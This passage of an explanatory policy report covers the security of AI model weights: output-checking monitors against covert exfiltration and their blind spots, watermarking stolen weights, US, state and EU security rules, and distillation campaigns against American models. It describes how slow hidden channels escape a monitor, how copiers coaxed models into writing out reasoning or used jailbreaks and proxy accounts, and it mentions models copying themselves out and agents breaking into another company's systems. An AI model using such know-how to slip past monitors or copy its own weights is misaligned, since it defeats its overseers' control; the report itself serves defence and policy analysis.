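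The attacks that escaped the new monitor were very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 33 trillion tokens of answers to steal a compressed 125-gigabyte copy of the weights (a trillion bits). But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 10,000 tokens, or about 30 answers as long as those in the test. If the thief had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system, that key could be enough to decrypt it.

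### What the check leaves open

The check detects hidden data but does not stop it from leaving. A company could hold each answer until it passes the check, but it would then have to check all its traffic and make customers wait. Otherwise, the company can slow suspicious accounts and isolate suspicious machines only after some data has left.

The check also covers only one channel. A thief could send data through the timing of messages, use a developer's laptop or walk out with a drive. The check does nothing against customers who train a rival model on genuine answers, because those answers are what the model should have produced.

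This method depends on the security of the verification server, the records and the random sampling. An intruder who controls the main servers may try to take over the verification server too. That server also holds another copy of the weights, which the company must guard. But it is easier to protect than the main servers because it does not serve customers and needs to send out little more than the results of its checks. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it separate hardware and staff.

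The 1% limit on false alarms also requires the prompts, model and equipment to stay similar to those in the trusted period. After a major change, the company has to collect honest answers again. If the intruder was already active during the trusted period, the monitor would treat some of the theft as normal.

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers on checking answers, but the experiments used open models, so the results do not show how well the check would work on Anthropic's models. Companies may also adopt the check to find software faults that change a model's answers, since the same comparison reveals these as well as theft.

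### Tracing stolen weights

If the weights leak, a hidden mark could help the owner prove where they came from. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to one layer of a model's weights to encode 128 bits of information, such as the time and the data centre that held the copy. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

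Such a mark could support a trade-secret case and show the company which system had leaked. Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The owner must also obtain the suspect weights to read the mark, which is easy if the thief publishes them but unlikely if a foreign intelligence service keeps them on its own servers.

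## Security duties and standards for AI developers

Companies mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their weights. A government that wants stronger security can ask companies what they are doing, advise them, make security a condition of public contracts, or pass a law with penalties. In 2023 the US government began requiring companies to answer questions about their security. It dropped that requirement in 2025 and has since relied on advice, contracts and voluntary agreements. California, New York and the European Union have passed binding rules.

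### The reports required in 2023

Executive Order 14110, which also created the Homeland Security programme, contained a federal duty to report on the security of model weights. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start demanding reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company that was developing a powerful general-purpose model, or intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

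- who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them
- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

Until the secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times common estimates for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in less than 12 days.

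Section 4.2 required companies to describe their security but not to improve it. A developer that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could have complied by reporting that fact. Officials would still have learned from the reports which companies held weights worth stealing and which of those companies most needed help.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, and the federal government has not since issued an order asking all large developers how they protect their weights.

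The reporting duty in Order 14110 was light. It affected few companies, set no security standard and required no licence. The White House's AI Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a fair worry about where the reports might have led.

### Advice instead of reports

*America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) counts 103 recommendations in the Action Plan. They are tasks for federal agencies and place no duty on developers. The plan proposes help against hackers and insiders, as well as technical standards for high-security AI data centres that handle sensitive government data. These centres would have to resist attacks by the most capable states, which is also the aim of RAND's SL5. Commercial developers could adopt the same standards, but the plan doesn't recommend this.

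The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that houses CAISI, also publishes voluntary guidance. Its January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models advises developers to identify who might steal a model. It also advises them to have adequate security before training a model whose safety depends on keeping it secret. In August 2025 NIST began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

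The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national-security challenge, according to SecurityWeek. In April 2024 the centre and its partners advised organisations to keep weights in a separate, tightly restricted area and to harden every interface that gives access to them. The advice was mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by others, so a frontier developer would already know most of it.

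Some members of Congress wanted the NSA to write something more ambitious, an "AI Security Playbook". Their House bill, *H.R. 3919*, concerned AI systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, such as models that match human experts in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or improving AI itself. It also called for identifying which levels of security would need heavy government involvement, and what it would take to build such systems inside a secure government facility. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a related Senate bill, ExecutiveGov reported.

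Congress enacted a smaller version in December 2025, as part of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. The guidance must identify:

- weaknesses peculiar to advanced AI
- the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a foreign state most
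- ways to detect attacks, respond to them and recover.

The section no longer contains the word "playbook" or the questions about government involvement. It sets no deadline and lets the NSA release the guidance at a classified level to recipients the agency chooses. No public version appears to exist yet, though developers may have seen a classified one.

This work has firmer legal support than the 2023 reports had. Congress had written the AI Security Center into law a year earlier, as Lawfare points out, so a president cannot end its statutory duties by revoking an order. NSPM-11 tells the NSA to offer willing companies help, which could include joint testing, research and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service.

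### Security as a condition of defence contracts

A stronger provision in the same defence act, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the defence secretary to write a security framework and make contractors follow it. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon, including cloud providers. It protects weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms", so it covers training secrets too.

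The required security depends on how much harm theft or tampering would do. The strictest rules must give the most capable AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command. Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of this security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Section 1513 leaves two important gaps. First, it covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires, so it would not cover a developer's newest model, which a thief might want most, while the company was still testing it internally. Second, its explicit mention of insider threats refers to the Defense Department's own workforce. The secretary could still require contractors to vet their staff, but the section does not require him to.

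Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department is to build the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing scheme for checking contractors. At the scheme's higher levels, independent or government assessors inspect a company's security. A contractor that falsely claims to comply could be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss plus penalties. The law firm Freshfields notes a steady run of settlements over contractors' cybersecurity in 2025.

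Contractors still appear to be waiting for the final terms. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. A neighbouring provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, required the department to review its own AI security by 31 August. According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), the department had to identify gaps, look at commercial tools for protecting AI systems while they run, and recommend any extra powers or money it needed.

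### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Where the 2023 order demanded reports on security, Executive Order 14409 asks developers for access to their models. The order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
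2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Under the final order, this process does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

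The order makes the government's access to a developer's model subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements protect the model against theft and insiders while officials have access to it, but they don't oblige the developer to vet its own engineers or secure its own servers.

It is hard to judge how strong the protections are because the order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the framework.

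The order's section on crime also does little about theft by insiders. It tells the attorney general to give priority to cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer, and it names the laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The priority would cover a hacker who stole weights with AI tools, but not an engineer who copied files by hand, as Linwei Ding did.

### The White House Accord

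Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord does not appear to cover theft.

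The controls concern how models behave. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities, including any that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and to ensure that models do not hack into other systems. A control that keeps a model inside its test environment might also stop it from copying its own weights out, but would not stop a spy or a dishonest employee from doing so.

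Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the accord, so it covers most of the leading American developers. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It may still become relevant to theft, because Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included weight security, the outside auditors would have to check it.

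### Binding rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to large developers whether or not they sell to the government. So does the European Union's AI Act, which also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
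|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Developers above similar thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a framework on securing unreleased weights | Much the same | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
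| Who checks | State attorney general, with incident reports to the emergency-services office | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires companies to follow the security frameworks they publish but does not set a minimum level of security. A framework must explain how the company prevents people inside or outside it from altering or transferring its model weights without permission. A company could comply by following a framework that protects against criminals but does not address foreign states. The law does not require outside audits, so the attorney general will depend heavily on public statements and on employees who report problems, whom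 the law protects from retaliation.

The law's incident-reporting duty is even weaker on theft. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly used a stolen model, the developer would not have to report it under this rule.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. It would have required developers to report the theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt, and it set a maximum penalty of $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

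The EU's rules are more specific. The AI Act itself requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, but a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet the duty. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders not backed by a state, and insiders. That resembles RAND's SL3, which an earlier draft of the code had named. The final code leaves each company to decide whether it should also expect attacks by foreign states. Its security measures include:

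- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- strong encryption of weights in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where feasible
- access only for the people and software that need it, with a review at least every six months
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces that reach the weights
- background checks on people who could gain access to the weights.

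A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. It must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days, whether or not the breach causes injury. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

The code is voluntary, and in 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that its security is adequate. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. The possible fines are also much larger than those in the American states. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in Europe, while SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is about half a percent of RAND's figure for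 the cost of training Gemini Ultra.

All three laws use computing power to determine which models they cover, a measure that becomes less reliable as training methods improve. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about an eighth as many two years later. It would then fall below the American thresholds but be just as valuable to steal. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

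### Bills before Congress

Several federal bills would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

The most direct proposal on theft is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It applies to developers that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Its definition of an incident includes the theft of weights, a model's attempt to copy itself out, and credible evidence of an attempted theft or a serious weakness. Unlike SB 53's definition, it does not require death or injury. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

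In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create general rules for frontier developers. The Congressional Research Service says the draft outlines transparency requirements and security testing for frontier models. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), which could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

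The other is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in August. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted the bill to cover the containment of AI models.

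Other bills would change what agencies and companies can do but would not require developers to secure their weights. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a federal Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the NSA's AI Security Center additional functions.

Representative Bob Latta proposed letting AI companies exchange information about security risks without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) includes among those risks the copying of weights and unauthorised distillation, if they could lead to grave harm or would benefit certain foreign states. Companies could also agree to delay a model's release on security grounds after notifying the attorney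 general and the Federal Trade Commission. They could not use the exemption to fix prices or divide up a market. Some senators also sought an antitrust exemption, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The defence act for fiscal 2027 is the most likely of these measures to pass soon, because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version in July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, 2026). Both chambers released new texts on 8 December, but these still differed, according to *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026). The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes an intelligence bill and a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems.

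A broader federal law may have to wait for the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects November's elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Voluntary or mandatory

The Trump administration prefers cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A policy framework that the White House (2026) sent to Congress in March proposes no new regulator and would override state AI laws. Supporters of this approach argue that regulation slows American companies in a race with China. They can also argue that security techniques change faster than legislation, and that a company may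 be more open about its weaknesses with an agency that cannot fine it.

A voluntary scheme, however, works only for the companies that join it. The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if its definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Commercial pressure makes developers more likely to decline when the measures are costly and would slow them but not their rivals, whereas a legal duty would slow the rivals too.

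Competition with China is a weaker argument against security rules than against most other regulation. Strict security slows American developers, and Chinese developers would not have to follow the same rules. But a Chinese company that obtained stolen weights would gain far more time than American developers would lose to most security rules. The argument is strongest against measures that disrupt daily research and add little protection.

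A better objection to a detailed legal standard is that RAND's experts could not agree on what the top security levels should contain, so a law that prescribed today's equipment could lock in the wrong design. The EU's code partly avoids this problem by having companies name the attackers they must stop and letting them choose equivalent measures.

Governments could require companies to report thefts and serious attempts, and to let qualified outsiders test their defences, without first settling those technical disputes. Both duties would cost little compared with securing a data centre. They are the two strongest candidates for compulsory rules, because without them a government cannot tell whether voluntary security is working. A legal duty to reach SL4 or SL5 would be premature for most models.

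Companies may also doubt how voluntary the present system is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate before officials ask, but they may hesitate to show officials what their next models can do.

### Another place to steal from

Sharing a model with an agency can give thieves a second target. The Congressional Research Service warns that combining sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results, and their answers would include training secrets.

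Government networks have lost very sensitive material before. In 2015 the US personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the agency that now decides which models count as covered frontier models. Giving trusted partners early access to a model adds risk, as the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos showed.

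The harm to a developer from a breach at a government agency depends on what the developer has shared. If officials only send questions to a model on the company's servers, an intruder in the agency's network might misuse that access or read the answers, but would not find the weights. Sharing a full copy of the weights would be much more dangerous, and RAND's SL4 rules out giving third parties any access to weights. Executive Order 14409 uses the word "access" without specifying which kind.

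Compulsory reports carry some of the same risk. Section 4.2 would have produced a file describing how every large developer protects its weights, and an attacker who obtained it could have used it to choose the easiest target. SB 53 lets companies remove sensitive security details from the frameworks they publish, but a regulator that receives the full version still has to protect it.

The developer's safest option is to keep the weights on its own machines and let officials test the model there. But the test in the 2026 order is classified, and the NSA may not want to run secret questions on servers whose logs a company's staff can read. One solution would be a secure room at the company where only staff with security clearances may work. Another could eventually be confidential computing, which would run the test on hardware that hides the questions from the company and the weights from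 the agency.

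## Copying a model through its answers, and the defences

Guards, limits on outgoing data and isolated networks can keep a company's weights on its own machines, but they don't stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complained publicly of large distillation campaigns. The White House and three security agencies then accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way on an industrial scale.

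### From questions to a second model

Developers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the model in training the *student*. A company that wants to copy a skill such as programming might work like this:

1. Its staff write or generate thousands of tasks that need the skill and send them to the teacher.
2. They collect the answers and throw out the bad ones. A program can run each piece of code and keep only those that pass a test.
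3. They train the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
4. They may then let the student attempt new tasks by itself while the teacher grades the attempts. The student learns from the grades through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.
5. They test the student, find its weak spots and send the teacher more questions about them.

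In step 3, software looks at each token in the teacher's answer and checks what probability, *q*, the student gave to that token. The student's error on the token is

loss = −log *q*

The loss is 0 if the student was certain of the right token, about 0.7 if it gave that token a 50% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave a 10% chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average loss. When Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised distillation in 2015, their student models learned from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A customer of a commercial model usually sees little more than the chosen words, so an outside copier learns less from each question and has to ask more questions.

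AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters found many published examples of this practice in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team can pay for one expensive query and train on the answer repeatedly.

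### Why copiers want the reasoning

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, may run to thousands of tokens and include the plan, intermediate results, mistakes and corrections. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, from which a student model can learn almost nothing about how to reach it. A student that sees only final answers has to discover useful steps by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

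A small number of reasoning traces can improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 AI chips. Before it, the model solved 8 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and afterwards it solved 15. Such brief training can't have taught it much new mathematics, so the traces probably showed it how to use knowledge it already had.

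When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It trained one Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and another of the same size by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and the other solved 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning traces, so the result shows what distillation can do under ideal conditions.

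For this reason, OpenAI has hidden the full traces of its reasoning models since it released o1 in September 2024. It shows summaries instead, which are less useful to a copier. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI test on programming and defensive security work, in which student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries.

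Copiers have looked for ways around the restriction. Anthropic found that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had asked its Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The written steps might differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but they could still teach a student model to work in steps.

### What the copy inherits

A student mainly acquires the skills that its training examples demonstrate. It does not get the teacher's weights or architecture, and it may know little about subjects the copier never asked about. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training hardly improved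 the models' results on factual and reasoning tests that the examples did not cover.

That study used models with at most 13 billion weights. Larger student models start with more knowledge and can probably make better use of a teacher's answers. But Michael Kratsios of the White House, a critic of distillation, conceded in his April memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, Asia Times reported.

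A model copied through its answers often lacks the original's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the owner's servers, and the copier never receives them. Others appear as refusals to answer harmful requests. The copy learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and someone collecting useful answers about programming would normally discard those.

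Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives missing safeguards as a main reason for concern, and accuses the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Distillation doesn't have to produce a model without safeguards, because the copier can train the student to refuse harmful requests or add its own screening. Anthropic's stronger point is that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

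A copier can also use the teacher to train the student to behave in ways the teacher's owner never intended. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

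### What the companies reported

The most detailed corporate account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which divides the 16 million exchanges among the three companies Anthropic accused.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
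| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80%, and Anthropic watched its campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with a deliberate effort to copy the newest abilities, although ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out.

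Some of the 16 million exchanges may have had nothing to do with training a rival. The American security agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Using Claude for programming in a country where Anthropic does not sell access breaks the company's rules, but it isn't distillation. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the traffic was ordinary programming. Its evidence about who held the accounts sounds strong, though, because it drew on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, matching observations from industry partners.

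Other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee in a letter that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

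A later campaign targeted reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, traces the activity back to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

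### The White House memorandum

Kratsios signed his memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026, two months after Anthropic's report. It describes foreign groups that use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and that *jailbreak* models, wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. It does not name any company.

In NSTM-4, the administration promised to tell American developers which foreign actors were trying to distil their models and how. It also promised to develop good practice with companies, help them coordinate their defences and, as quoted by Just Security, "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable. NSTM-4 is a policy statement that created no binding rules, and the White House announced no sanctions with it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

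The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the memorandum to go further. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific ways of holding copiers accountable and for a policy on how distillation relates to access to advanced chips. The memorandum's vagueness left the administration room to bargain with Beijing before deciding on penalties, but it also left the companies involved with little immediate reason to stop copying.

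### Transfer stations and shared subscriptions

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

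Much of the traffic went through *transfer stations*, which are grey-market resellers of access to a model's API. An API is the interface through which other programs send the model questions. A developer in China sends a request to the station, which forwards it through an account that appears to belong to a permitted customer elsewhere and returns the answer. The American provider sees the station's account and may never learn who asked the question.

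Copiers also spread their requests across several routes, including the developer's own API, cloud companies that offer the same model, and aggregators that sell access to many models. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that choose a route for each request based on availability and remaining quota. If a provider blocks one route, these systems move the traffic to another.

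Teams of developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. A subscription has a fixed monthly fee, whereas API customers normally pay for each token, so a team that uses a subscription up to its limit can get answers much more cheaply. The agencies therefore advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription price, and to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately.

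The agencies' description of these methods fits well with Anthropic's. In February Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The two reports may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had shared its technical evidence with the authorities.

### Dates that do not fit

The advisory is less convincing on which models the companies copied. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give and too late to help train the original R1 or V3. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps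 the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1.

The agencies may have been using the model names loosely. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several new versions of V3 later that year, the last of them after GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would explain only part of the list, because even the updated R1 came out before GPT-5. The advisory also describes R1 as "released in early 2025", which points to the original version.

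Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Moonshot could have run this model on its own computers, without a fraudulent account or a transfer station. Learning from it hardly fits the agencies' allegation of extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities". The agencies seem to have listed every American model they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not the use was authorised.

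The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company got through distillation. The figure is incomplete, as DeepSeek said when it published it, because it covers the final training run of V3 but not the earlier research and experiments. But adding the price of the distilled answers would barely change it. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens written by its mid-range models, so a billion tokens would have cost $15,000. The agencies' objection makes sense only if "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the models that produced those answers.

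These mistakes don't clear the accused companies. The agencies probably hold classified evidence, and the companies' own reports support the general accusation. But the advisory is poor evidence that DeepSeek copied American models to build the original R1, the model that first made many people think a Chinese developer had nearly caught up.

### How much distillation contributed

Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategies, "not merely a supplement". In the Reuters investigation, an American official similarly described industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

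No independent estimate appears to settle how much the copiers gain from distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions against them, accepts that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. A good estimate would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without, and only the companies themselves could do that.

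The volume of distilled data is a poor measure of its effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But the *s1* experiment, which used 1,000 traces, showed that a few well-chosen examples late in training can have a disproportionately large effect.

In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model, V3, had learned from web pages, which contain a lot of text written by other companies' models. This would explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which many people had taken as proof of copying. The researchers had an interest in denying that they had copied, but their paper described a version of R1 that learned to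 reason through reinforcement learning without any worked examples, and other laboratories have since obtained similar results with the same approach.

The case that distillation helped is stronger for later models and for particular skills. Moonshot and MiniMax collected millions of answers about coding and using tools, and they are unlikely to have kept paying for useless ones. Distillation probably saved such companies months of work in these areas. It is much less likely to explain their overall progress, because a developer needs a capable base model, chips and engineers to make good use of another model's answers.

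The Chinese government defends the technique. When American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard method of developing AI. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to copy American models. China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

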